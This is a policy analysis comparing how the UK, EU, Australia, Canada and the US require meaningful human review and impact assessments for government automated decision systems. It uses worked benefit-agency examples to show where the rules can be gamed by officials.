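Strict tests are expensive to meet because they require more staff. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, 200 cases a day need 50 hours of work, or nearly seven officials. If the agency cannot hire them, Marta will get through 30 cases a day and the backlog will grow by 170. After 20 working days, 3,400 people will be waiting. Some may be better off waiting, because their benefit continues until someone reviews the cut. For new applicants, who receive nothing while they wait, the delay could do more harm than the errors that proper review prevents.

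An agency may instead try to look compliant, for example by keeping the "approve" button inactive for two minutes and making reviewers tick a box for each of the ICO's criteria. Marta would then produce a thorough record of involvement without thinking any harder. Green's warning matters more here because the record would reassure a court as well as the public.

This is a good argument against demanding a full human review of every decision, but a weaker one against a strict definition of meaningful involvement. If Marta's 17-second approvals count as human decisions, the claimants lose the protections for automated decisions and get nothing in return. Under a strict definition, the agency at least has to admit that the software decided.

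The consequences of that admission depend on the country. A UK agency can often keep the automated process and provide the Article 22C safeguards, so it has less reason to hire token reviewers. An EU agency without suitable legislation has to stop or add a person, which gives it a stronger motive to make the person look involved. The British approach seems more honest on this point, but claimants have to act for themselves. South Africa's relief grant also allows appeals, but they exclude new evidence and almost never succeed. A right to human intervention would protect claimants just as little if the reviewer spent 17 seconds on the file, which is why Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applies the same standard to reviews before and after a decision.

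Marta's agency could also have officials review only the 40 proposed cuts each day and five of the 160 unchanged cases, chosen at random. At 15 minutes each, the cuts would take ten hours and the random checks another 75 minutes, so the agency would need one and a half officials instead of nearly seven. The other 155 decisions would be openly automated, so an EU agency would need a law permitting them, and a UK agency would have to offer the safeguards. Some of the people affected would be receiving too little, perhaps because their rent had gone up. If the random checks found three or four such cases a month, that would suggest roughly 100 among the month's 3,200 unchanged decisions, and the agency would have to look for them.

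## How Australia assesses government AI for its effects on people

Australia has no general equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22. Government policy instead requires federal agencies to assess many uses of AI before launch. The policy grew out of a promise that Australia's governments made in 2024 to put "the rights, wellbeing and interests of people first".

### From a promise to a questionnaire

In 2022, New South Wales became the first government in the world to make an AI assurance framework mandatory, according to the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Project teams had to document their system's risks, plan how to reduce them and set out who was accountable. The state's current version covers every use of AI, as Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* explains. Agencies answer 16 questions, and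 their answers determine the overall risk level and the further checks they must complete, which can include a human rights impact assessment. The NSW Government's *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024) treats a system as a potential elevated risk if it produces or directly influences a government decision with a legal or similarly significant effect.

The promise itself comes from the federal, state and territory ministers for data and digital matters, who made it in their opening statement to the national framework of 21 June 2024. The framework translates it into practices under Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles. Four of these principles carry most of the promise:

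| Principle | Main practices |
|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Document the purpose and risks, consider alternatives to AI, consult affected groups and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Human-centred values | Comply with human rights law, involve people with different experiences of life and make services usable for everyone |
| Contestability | Tell people their rights and give them a way to object, with timely human review |
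| Accountability | Name the people responsible, train staff, encourage them to raise concerns and avoid overreliance on AI |

This list has an obvious place for rights and wellbeing, but not for interests. An agency would learn about people's interests mainly by consulting them. The framework uses "will" for complying with the law and mostly "should" for the rest, including consultation.

The federal policy first took effect in September 2024. The year before, dozens of federal AI projects had gone ahead with little regard for governance frameworks, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The first version required agencies to name an accountable official and publish a general statement about AI, but each agency decided how to govern individual systems. Version 2.0, in force since 15 December 2025, makes impact assessments mandatory.

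The official language has shifted. In October 2024 the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which runs the policy, repeated the people-first promise in a draft of the assessment. The overview of version 2.0 describes a framework for "accelerated and sustainable adoption" of AI, with government setting an example of responsible use. The emphasis has changed more than the substance, because the new version requires considerably more of agencies than the old one did.

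Government departments and other agencies that are not separate corporations must apply the policy, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025). The policy exempts Defence, the intelligence agencies, and the intelligence work of the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs.

### A model that picks benefit claims for review

Suppose a benefits agency pays 500,000 people and can review 20,000 of them each year. It wants to train a model on past reviews to predict which payments are wrong, so officers can check those first. An officer will still decide every case. Priya, who manages the project, is the *assessing officer*, the person who completes the impact assessment.

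She first checks whether the policy applies, and must do so while the agency is still designing the system. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* gives five criteria, any one of which is enough:

- the AI could cause more than insignificant harm
- it will materially influence administrative decisions
- the public may deal with it directly, or be significantly affected by it, without human review
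- it uses personal, sensitive or security-classified data
- the DTA has declared this kind of use an elevated risk.

Priya's model clearly meets the criteria on harm and personal data. It probably also influences decisions, since officers will rarely cancel a payment that nobody has picked for review. An agency can experiment before applying the policy only if it has not committed to a design and the experiment creates no risk to people, privacy or security. Training the model on real claims would probably not meet these conditions.

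The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) next has Priya define the problem without mentioning AI, then outline other ways to solve it, which may be "cheaper, safer or more reliable". This could be the most valuable step in the assessment. If 4% of payments are wrong, reviewing 20,000 people at random would find about 800 errors. A model that found errors at three times that rate would find 2,400, or 1,600 more. But a text message reminding people to report a pay rise might prevent one error in ten, which is 2,000 errors, and nobody would face an investigation. However, Priya only has to outline the alternatives briefly, so she could write just two sentences about text messages.

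She then maps the people the model may affect directly or indirectly, including recipients, their children, the officers who will review the cases, and the landlords and shops that depend on the payments. The guidance suggests a workshop with a diverse team, but all its members can be officials.

### Rating the risks

*Inherent risk* is the risk before the agency adds new safeguards, with only its existing or standard ones in place. *Residual risk* is what remains after it adds the new ones. Priya rates the inherent risk in eight categories by combining how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. Her ratings might look like this:

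| Risk | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Less accessible services | Low | People apply in the same way as before |
| Unfair discrimination | High | Past reviews concentrated on certain groups, and the model may learn this |
| Stereotyping | Medium | Officers may come to see some groups as dishonest |
| Harm to people, communities, organisations or the environment | Medium | People may miss rent while officers check their payments |
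| Privacy | Medium | The model combines records from several sources |
| Security of sensitive data | Low | The data stay in protected systems |
| Security of the AI system | Low | The agency builds and runs it in-house |
| Reputation and public confidence | Medium | The public remembers Robodebt |

The overall rating is the highest of the individual ratings, so this is a high-risk use. An average would have fallen between low and medium, and good data security would have hidden the danger of discrimination. When officials are unsure or disagree, they should choose the higher rating.

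These rules are sensible, but the ratings used in them are less reliable. The guidance describes five levels of consequence, largely according to how many people a problem affects and how quickly the agency fixes it. Discrimination counts as "minor" if it is limited to a few people and corrective measures keep the effects small. A system that badly harms very few people, for instance by leading to a family's eviction, is difficult to place on this scale. The lower levels also tend to depend on somebody noticing the problem, but the Dutch benefits agency used nationality in its childcare model for more than five years.

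Priya could also rely too much on existing safeguards. Her agency already has officers who review claims. If she treats their review as a standard safeguard, she might lower the discrimination rating from high to medium before anyone has checked whether the officers would notice a discriminatory selection.

An earlier draft from the Digital Transformation Agency also required officials to rate the risk that an AI system would influence decisions about people. The final version drops this category, though influence on decisions is still one of the criteria for applying the policy. If a system's main danger is that officials will follow it too readily, the assessing officer now has to remember to count that risk under another category.

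If every risk is low, the assessment can end here once an *approving officer* agrees. Otherwise the agency has to complete the full assessment, redesign the system until the risks are low, or drop it.

### The full assessment

Priya must now define fairness for this model. Suppose that among people whose payments are correct, the model picks 3% of those in cities and 9% of those in remote areas for review. It may satisfy *individual fairness*, because two people with the same record get the same score, but it fails *group fairness*, because people in remote areas whose payments are correct are three times as likely to face a review. The agency should consult the people affected, choose a definition and set a measurable limit, such as picking no group at more than 1.25 times the average rate. Because the agency chooses the limit itself, it could set one that this model would pass, such as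 allowing people in remote areas to be picked up to three times as often as people in cities.

Officials should "consult an appropriate source of advice" on human rights or otherwise ensure that the system complies, and explain why if they have done neither. The guidance lists the seven main human rights treaties that Australia has joined. Its examples concern surveillance, online forums and decisions that AI makes on a person's behalf. One of the treaties protects the right to social security, the most relevant right here, but Priya would have to know this herself.

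To prevent overreliance, the designers can remind officers to question the results, warn them when they accept a risky decision, and offer several options instead of one. The agency should then study how officers behave to confirm that these measures work, which is better than relying on reminders alone. But officials do not have to measure how many of the model's mistakes the officers catch, so Priya could report only that the officers find the reminders helpful.

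Training should enable officers to notice errors and to "decide when to disregard, override or reverse the AI outputs". Officers also need the authority to act on that decision. For example, more training would not let Australia's aged-care assessors change a home-care level. Priya has to consider this authority separately, under accountability.

The government's technical standard for AI is firmer on this point. *Statement 10*, from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), says agencies "must" define when a person should take over from the system and how authorised staff can override it. But the standard as a whole is not compulsory. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* suggests that senior officials strongly encourage its use, and an agency can record it as "not applied".

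The agency should also be ready to "quickly and safely disengage" the system if it finds a problem it cannot resolve. The main examples are data breaches, unauthorised access and compromised systems. Under the advice on fairness, an agency may also need to switch off a system that misses its fairness limits. In Priya's case, somebody must know how to choose the next day's reviews without the model if the agency switches it off.

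The treatment of legal advice is a weak point. Priya has to say whether the agency has obtained any and summarise the subject, but she should leave out the lawyers' conclusions because the agency might otherwise lose its right to keep the advice confidential. She could write "advice obtained on the use of tax data" even if the lawyers had warned against using the data. An approving officer who read only the form would be no better informed than the Cabinet was about Robodebt, so the officer should insist on seeing the advice itself.

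Finally, Priya lists every medium and high risk with its safeguards and chooses an overall residual rating. She had to use the highest individual rating for the overall inherent risk, but the guidance gives no such rule for residual risk. So she could in principle rate the overall residual risk as medium even if discrimination is still a high risk after all the safeguards.

### Who approves the system

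The approving officer needs "appropriate authority" but can come from the same part of the agency as the project. The Digital Transformation Agency says the person accountable for the system may also be its assessing or approving officer. So the head of Priya's division could be responsible for both delivering the model and approving its assessment.

For high-risk uses, the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) *AI use case impact assessment* also requires an agency to report the risks to its accountable official and place the system under a designated board or a senior executive. If the agency decides to launch the system, it must notify the DTA and review it at least once a year. The notification "is not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case", and no residual risk rating automatically stops a launch.

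The main requirements compare with the main recommendations as follows:

| An agency must | An agency should, or should consider whether to |
|---|---|
| Check early whether the policy applies, and record the answer | Consult the people affected |
| Finish the assessment and apply the agreed safeguards before launch | Run a pilot, or explain why not |
| Name an accountable owner and list the use in an internal register | Publish information about the particular use |
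| Monitor the system and update the assessment after a material change | Tell people when AI has materially influenced an action with a significant effect on them |
| Review high-risk uses every year | Take advice on human rights |
| Give staff and the public a way to report AI safety concerns | Offer an alternative to dealing with the AI |

The table makes the division look slightly cleaner than it is. An agency has to use the DTA's tool or an internal process that includes all of its provisions, so Priya must answer the question on consultation. But she can answer it by writing "we did not consult recipients because the model only selects cases". Some recommendations also overlap with legal duties, such as those under privacy and discrimination law.

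The people whose payments depend on the model cannot block its use. They may have a chance to comment, and they can report a concern or seek a review of a decision about their own payment. The agency should make sure that using AI does not reduce their existing review rights, and that somebody can explain the decision to a tribunal. A successful appeal changes only the decision under review, and the model stays in use.

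### What the public can see

Each agency must publish a statement about its general approach to AI and update it every year. Agencies also keep an internal list of individual AI systems and their risk ratings, which they share with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months under that agency's *Strategy and oversight*. The policy's assessment requirements do not require an agency to publish a completed assessment, though someone might obtain one through a freedom of information request.

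Under the guidance, agencies should consider publishing the purpose, benefits and risks of each use where appropriate, but they may publish less, or nothing, if the information would significantly increase the risk of fraud or non-compliance. Priya's agency could easily claim this exception for a model used to find incorrect payments. It would have good reason to withhold the exact indicators, because people could use them to avoid a review. That reason does not apply to the model's error rates or the fairness limit, which would help the public judge the system without helping anyone cheat.

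Outsiders can learn little from the general statements. The website APS AI Tracker uses language models to compare successive versions of them. Its page *Department of Social Services* reports that in early 2026 the department listed most of the policy's requirements as "in development". The department also said that a person checks all AI outputs before anyone acts on them. As far as the tracker's summary shows, it did not say how well those checks work.

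Agencies can also withdraw commitments. In June 2026 the media regulator replaced its commitment not to plan AI for services that the public might use directly. According to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority*, the regulator now says only that it "does not currently deploy" AI in direct interactions with the public. A narrower statement may simply be more accurate and does not prove that an agency behaves differently, but it gives the public less to hold the agency to.

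### First Nations communities

Suppose Priya's model treats frequent changes of address as a sign of error, and people in a remote First Nations community often stay with relatives in different houses. Officers might review a third of the community's recipients in a year, compared with 4% nationally. Even if the officers clear everyone, those recipients will have had to answer letters about a normal way of living.

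Under the policy, officials can treat this as a harm to the community as well as to each recipient. The criteria for deciding which uses to assess mention "the collective rights of cultural groups including First Nations peoples". The rating stage covers discrimination and harm to communities and groups, but has no separate category for collective rights. The guidance advises officials to consider the views of marginalised people, because officials may lack the life experience to appreciate these risks fully.

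All agencies in the Australian Public Service must also implement the Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data. *Indigenous data* means any information that is about Indigenous peoples and may affect them, collectively or individually. The framework is based on respect for cultural heritage, informed consent, privacy and trust. It also draws on the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which cover who benefits from data and who decides how others may use it.

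Privacy here includes group privacy. Priya could remove every name from the records and still hold Indigenous data, because a table of address changes in the community describes its members collectively. She should check whether she can separate the data by Indigenous status, because otherwise she could not see that the model picks First Nations recipients more often. She should also look for evidence of meaningful involvement by qualified Indigenous people and consider whether communities can control how the agency uses and represents their data.

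If a system could significantly affect First Nations people, the guidance calls it "critical" to consult their representatives meaningfully. It also tells officials to apply the idea of "free, prior and informed consent" from the UN's declaration on Indigenous rights. This is the closest the process comes to letting affected people block a system, since meaningful consent requires being able to refuse. But the guidance does not explain what an agency must do if a community says no. Priya could record the objection as a risk, describe a safeguard and carry on. For a refusal to have any effect, the agency would have to agree in advance to respond by removing the address indicator or keeping the community's data out of the model.

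The policy lets agencies decide whether to add their own safeguards, and some may do so. The federal agency for Indigenous affairs, NIAA, says it will align its process with the DTA's and use it to identify risks to cultural safety as well as to privacy and security. By contrast, APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs* reports that the department dropped a specific commitment to engage veterans when it considers new AI proposals, and now refers to general consultation through existing channels.

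### What happened when agencies tried the tool

From September to November 2024, staff at 21 volunteer agencies tested a draft of the tool on 43 uses of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that 22 assessments ended at the first stage because the risks were low. Another 14 went further, and agencies did not specify the stage for the remaining seven. By the end of the pilot, none of the 14 was complete or had passed legal review. Two of the 43 uses had a high rating.

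Sixteen agencies returned 23 surveys. Of these, 57% rated the assessment four out of five for usefulness, and none gave it five. About two-thirds reported that it had identified risks that existing processes would have missed, including some from large agencies with extensive controls of their own, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*.

Probably the most important result is that in about 41% of survey responses, participants said the assessment had led to changes in the project. This makes the assessment more than paperwork, but the figure represents only about nine projects, at agencies that had volunteered, and does not show whether the changes protected anyone. The DTA tested whether people could use the form and did not examine whether their answers were right.

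According to nearly 90% of responses, staff completed the document within five working days. But one assessment took more than 20 working days and involved over 20 officials, and it may be a better guide to a system like Priya's.

Rating the risks was the hardest part, and 43% of responses mentioned it. Participants said assessing officers "don't know what they don't know". The draft had officers rate each risk as it would be after safeguards, so they had to judge the risk and the safeguards at the same time. The final version has them start with the inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards.

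The DTA also suggests that some agencies may have rated risky systems as low risk because they knew too little about AI. This undermines its conclusion that there was no strong evidence for a central body to oversee high-risk uses, which rested partly on agencies having reported only two such uses. If agencies miss high risks, they will report few high-risk uses whether or not a central body is needed. The DTA says it may reconsider if the number grows.

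A second team could have rated the same 22 low-risk uses without seeing the first ratings. If it had rated five of them medium or high, about a quarter would have skipped the full assessment by mistake. This test would take little work, and the DTA could still run it on the registers that agencies will send.

After the pilot, the Digital Transformation Agency decided to rename the "assurance framework" an "impact assessment tool". The new name avoids confusion with the national framework and reflects the agency's view that the form supports other checks and is not a comprehensive assurance process by itself. Its designers did not intend agencies to treat a completed form as proof of safety.

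### The deadlines

| Date | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2026 | Have a strategic position on adopting AI |
| 15 December 2026 | Assess new uses, name their owners and keep an internal register |
| 30 April 2027 | Check existing uses and apply the policy to those it covers |

Agencies had to explain how they would embrace the opportunities of AI six months before they had to assess its effects on people. They needed time to train staff and set up boards, and the DTA encouraged them to move sooner. But a benefits agency that launched a model on 1 November 2026 could run it for almost six months before the policy required an assessment.

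### Whether fixed rules count as AI

All these requirements apply only to AI systems. The policy uses a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside this definition, as it would under the EU's AI Act, because simple division involves no inference.

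It is less clear whether the policy covers the aged-care assessment tool. The health department says the tool is not AI, and if that is right, the policy does not apply. But the weights in regression equations like the tool's usually come from fitting the equations to past data. The OECD's definition also says that systems differ in how far they adapt after launch, so a formula can be AI even if it never changes in use. The wording therefore supports an argument for including the tool, but in practice the policy probably does not cover it, because each agency decides whether its own systems are covered and the department has already said this one is not AI.

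The national framework suggests a broader approach, in which governments could tell staff to apply assurance processes whenever a team identifies AI in its project, a supplier says its product uses AI, or the public believes a system uses it. The aged-care tool would easily meet the last test. But the framework offers these tests only as examples, and the federal criteria do not include them. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment guideline* lets officials assess products when it is unclear whether they contain AI, because many of the risks are the same as in other automated decision software.

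Priya could use the gap to avoid the assessment by replacing the model with a handwritten list that gives two points for three changes of address, one point for casual work, and so on. The list might pick almost the same people, including a third of the remote community, but the AI policy would no longer apply. Privacy law, administrative law and the Ombudsman's advice on automated decisions would still apply. The Attorney-General is preparing a general framework for automated decisions, which could close the gap if it covers software according to what it does to people rather than how it works.

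### The case for self-assessment

The people who build a system know most about it and can still change it easily while they are designing it. An outside body would usually see the proposal only once it was finished. It would also have to spend time on simple cases, which made up at least half of those in the pilot, and legal teams alone often need several weeks. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) argues that clear guidance and consistent standards give agencies the confidence to innovate while keeping their systems safe and fair. A written assessment also creates a record, so if Priya wrongly states that the model treats remote areas fairly, an auditor or the Ombudsman can later ask what she based this on.

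The central objection, made in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023), is that identifying and assessing risks does not ensure that anyone avoids them. The institute, a British research body, wants assessments to be part of a larger system with independent audits and oversight bodies.

Self-assessment also gives Priya a reason to underrate the risks. If she rates them all low, she can finish within days. A single high rating means eight more sections to complete, scrutiny by a board or senior executive, notification of the DTA and yearly reviews. Under the guidance, she should be "objective and honest", and most officials probably try to be. But the extra work falls on the person who gives the rating, and nobody outside the agency routinely checks the rating.

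Some states leave less to the project team. New South Wales makes certain checks compulsory when a team gives particular answers. In Western Australia, an advisory board reviews projects that cost more than A$5 million, draw on a particular digital fund, or still have a mid-range or higher risk after safeguards. The federal government could adopt a similar threshold without requiring review of minor tools such as grammar checkers. However, Western Australia's test still depends on an agency's own estimate of residual risk, so the board would also need to review some projects that agencies rate as low risk.

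Publishing assessments might achieve more at a lower cost. The officials behind Robodebt's Cabinet proposal could have made an assessment form as misleading as the proposal. But if the department had had to publish the form, members of the appeals tribunal could have compared it with the debts based on averaged income that they were already setting aside.

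## Assessments required before use in Canada, the United States and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to publish their assessments. It comes from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and administration. The directive took effect in April 2019, and the government last amended it in June 2025.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers more kinds of software than Australia's AI policy does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to any system that replaces or assists an official's judgement in an administrative decision, whether the system learned from data or follows rules that people wrote. Scoring a claimant, summarising their file for an officer and recommending a refusal all count,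 even if the officer makes the final decision. If Priya replaced her model with a handwritten list of points, the Australian policy would no longer apply, but in Canada she would still have to assess the list.

The directive does not apply to software that only performs a calculation or checks a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. This exclusion should not cover a scheme like Robodebt, even if the department running it described income averaging as arithmetic, because the software took over a judgement that officers used to make. The directive also exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly changed them, and it doesn't bind the tax agency, which has its own legislation. About 97 institutions have to comply.

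### From answers to an impact level

Departments complete a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about *mitigation*, the measures that reduce the risk. They do this once when design begins and again before launch, and publish the second set of results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the current scoring:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
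|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The percentage of the 169 points that a system scores determines its level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and level IV (very high) from 76%.

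Because the points are added up, low scores in some areas can offset a very high score in another. A system with the maximum for both its impact and the type of decision, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is level II. Even the maximum for project risks would only bring it to 49%. Real systems would normally score points in the other areas too, but Australia avoids the problem by using the highest single rating.

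It is also odd that officials who don't know the answer to a question are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for risk, it means that a team that knows little about its data can get a lower score than one that has investigated its data and found problems. In Australia, officials who are unsure should choose the higher rating.

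### What each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the requirements. In the 2023 version, the main ones were:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that software is involved | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same, plus published documentation | As level III |
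| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one with every refusal | As level II | As level II |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision, but this only points them to whatever appeals already exist. The lawyer Mabkhout (2026) notes in *Directive* that the directive gives affected people no remedy of its own.

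The 2025 amendments increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable and strengthened testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Mabkhout, who describes the amended text, confirms that a person must still make the final decision at levels III and IV. She criticises the directive for requiring only this and not dealing with automation bias.

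Even Australia's aged-care system, whose officials have to accept the software's result, might satisfy a rule that "the final decision must be made by a human". The 2023 directive also required "specific human intervention points" earlier in the process, but did not specify what the person must be able to do at those points. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, proposed that people review results for accuracy at levels III and IV and be able to override them. It also proposed that departments record overrides and complaints and use them to find problems.

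### A system at 55%

Suppose a Canadian department builds a system that approves or refuses grants for home repairs. It scores 93 of the 169 risk points, or 55%, which puts it at level III, so an officer must decide every application.

The department also has good safeguards. If a project earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. This lowers the system's score to 79 points, just under 47%, and the system drops to level II. An officer no longer has to decide each application, and the department's most senior official no longer has to approve the launch. The department must still consult one expert and explain each refusal to the applicant.

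A project needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the deduction, and with 61 it gets none. In this example, one point determines whether a family is entitled to have a person decide its application. One point can make the same difference for any system with a risk score between 51% and 58%. For scores between 76% and 88%, the deduction moves a system from level IV to level III, so it needs one expert reviewer instead of two and no longer needs the Treasury Board's approval.

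One argument for the deduction is that the prospect of a lower level gives departments a reason to add safeguards at the design stage, when they first complete the questionnaire and changes are still easy to make. Another is that having a person decide does not always reduce errors, as the earlier calculations on human review showed. If the department had tested its system and found it more accurate than officers, removing the officer from simple applications could be reasonable.

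But the department also earns points for things other than accuracy, such as an audit trail, reasons generated by the system, a recourse process and privacy protections. An audit trail helps someone work out later why a family was refused, but doesn't prevent the refusal. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that earned none of them could still qualify with 62 of the other 67. It could then remove the human decision-maker without having asked any homeowners what they thought.

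A simple fix would be to let mitigation lower the score but not remove the requirement for a human decision. The department could still ask to drop that requirement with evidence that this would not harm applicants. Under the present rule, it can choose to keep an officer at level II, but the officer's salary is an obvious target for cuts when budgets are tight.

### What Canadian departments have published

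The federal government's first public register of AI systems lists more than 400 from 42 institutions. By early 2026, departments had published only 32 impact assessments, according to Mabkhout, who takes this as a sign that the directive has had fairly limited effects.

This does not mean that 92% of systems break the rules, because the register includes systems that departments are still considering or developing, and many of the others have nothing to do with decisions about people. The register also leaves out some software that the directive covers, because a system of fixed rules may need an assessment without being AI. Officials compiled the register from existing records, including the published assessments, so it is a poor way to find systems that departments never reported. A better check would be to sample benefit and permit programs, ask what software officers use, and see whether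 each relevant system has an assessment.

Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line with the amended directive, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American risk framework to Canada, gives the same date. The deadline applies to systems from before 24 June 2025, but software from before April 2020 still seems to be exempt. That exemption may cover Chinook, a tool that summarises visa applications for immigration officers and has been in use since 2018. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool and not AI, but this would not exempt it from the directive, since the government's own guide covers summaries given to officers.

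Published assessments show how much the requirements depend on a system's level. An older assessment from the Government of Canada placed a machine-learning system for employment insurance work at level I, so the department did not need to notify claimants or consult an expert. Under another, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system meant to reduce the employment insurance backlog, the department had to post a notice and consult one expert. Both systems received low levels, and neither needed a person to make the final decision. Although employment insurance replaces the wages of people who have lost their jobs, a system that sorts work for staff can pose much less risk than one that refuses claims. The level alone does not show whether the department answered the assessment questions correctly.

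*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined whether publication helps the people affected. It compared applicants' discussions on Reddit with the immigration department's assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, and with the expert review of that assessment. The documents emphasised transparency and safeguards, while applicants tried to work out from each other's cases how the department made its decisions. The study also found that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting. An applicant whose file is in a slower queue may miss a funeral, even if the visa is eventually approved.

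The study suggests that applicants will not find out from a document written for auditors why their own case is slow. It does not show that the system treats people badly, because people who post on Reddit are not typical of all applicants, and those who are waiting usually cannot tell whether software caused the delay.

The peer review is a more useful protection, because someone outside the project examines the system and the department must publish the findings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in 2023 required the department to publish them before launch. But the department chooses the expert, who may work for another government body or be a contractor the department pays. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends, but doesn't require, including affected groups in consultations where possible.

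The penalties for ignoring the directive are internal. The Treasury Board could in theory withhold money from a department. Mabkhout thinks that in practice only the senior official in charge of the program would probably be held responsible, and only if somebody decided to act. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a critical study of the AI register, similarly points out that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutions' incentives and on how institutions carry out the assessments.

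### High-impact AI in the United States

American federal agencies are subject to memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. Its strictest rules are for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Some uses, including decisions about access to important government benefits, count as high-impact unless the agency explains in writing why they do not.

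"Principal basis" is a narrower test than Canada's "assists". The Social Security Administration could argue that medical records are the principal basis for a disability decision and that its IMAGEN program only helps the examiner find them, even though a record the program misses could change the result.

An agency must first test a high-impact AI system in a way that reflects how it will work in practice, and plan how to reduce the risks. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the possible effects on people, the costs and when to reassess the system. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review it, and a responsible official must formally accept the remaining risk.

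Once the system is running, the agency monitors it for poor performance and harmful effects. It must train the people who operate the system and provide suitable human oversight, including, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The agency must also consider feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

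Several of these practices were already in the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024, which M-25-21 replaced. The earlier memorandum separated AI that affected rights from AI that affected safety, and gave agencies until December 2024 to comply. For systems that affected rights, agencies also had to look specifically for unlawful discrimination and reduce it, consult affected communities, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them choose a human alternative.

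M-25-21 dropped the separate duties to notify people and let them opt out, along with the specific requirements on algorithmic discrimination. An agency may still find discrimination through its testing or impact assessment, and civil rights law still applies. The loss of notice is harder to make up for, because a claimant who receives an ordinary refusal letter may have the right to a human review but no reason to suspect that software made the decision. Grant applicants in South Africa, by contrast, know that software refused them.

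An agency can also waive a practice if its chief AI officer assesses the risks of the particular system and concludes in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must track the waivers and report each one to OMB within 30 days, and the agency publishes a summary with its reasons.

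The first ground is sensible, since turning off a fraud filter for a month of tests, for example, might expose thousands of people to identity theft. The second is much broader, because almost any careful review slows an agency down. If hundreds of thousands of people were waiting for a decision, a chief AI officer could plausibly argue that more human review was an unacceptable impediment. The same officer is responsible for promoting the use of AI in the agency. Requiring someone outside the agency to approve each waiver would add little work if waivers are as rare as they should be.

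Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply and has no waiver. This sanction is stronger than any in the Canadian directive, but each agency applies it to itself. The memorandum requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses, but not the full impact assessments or test results. The public can therefore learn that an agency has tested a system without learning how often the system was wrong.

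### Fundamental rights assessments in the European Union

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, requires organisations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use certain high-risk AI systems, regardless of who built them. Public bodies must do so for nearly all the high-risk uses listed in the Act, except those in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The same rule applies to private companies that provide public services. Other firms must carry out the assessment if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

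If Marta's agency were in the EU and its benefits system counted as AI, the assessment would have to cover:

- how the agency will use the system in its work
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they may suffer
- how human oversight will work
- what the agency will do if the harms occur, including how it will govern the system and handle complaints.

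An honest answer to the fifth item would state how little time Marta has for each case and how much of it she loses whenever she disagrees with a recommendation. But Article 27 requires only a description, so the agency could write only that "a trained officer reviews every recommendation". It does not have to measure how many mistakes she catches. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes an EDPS checklist for judging whether human intervention can work in practice. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, but a national agency could use it to give a better answer.

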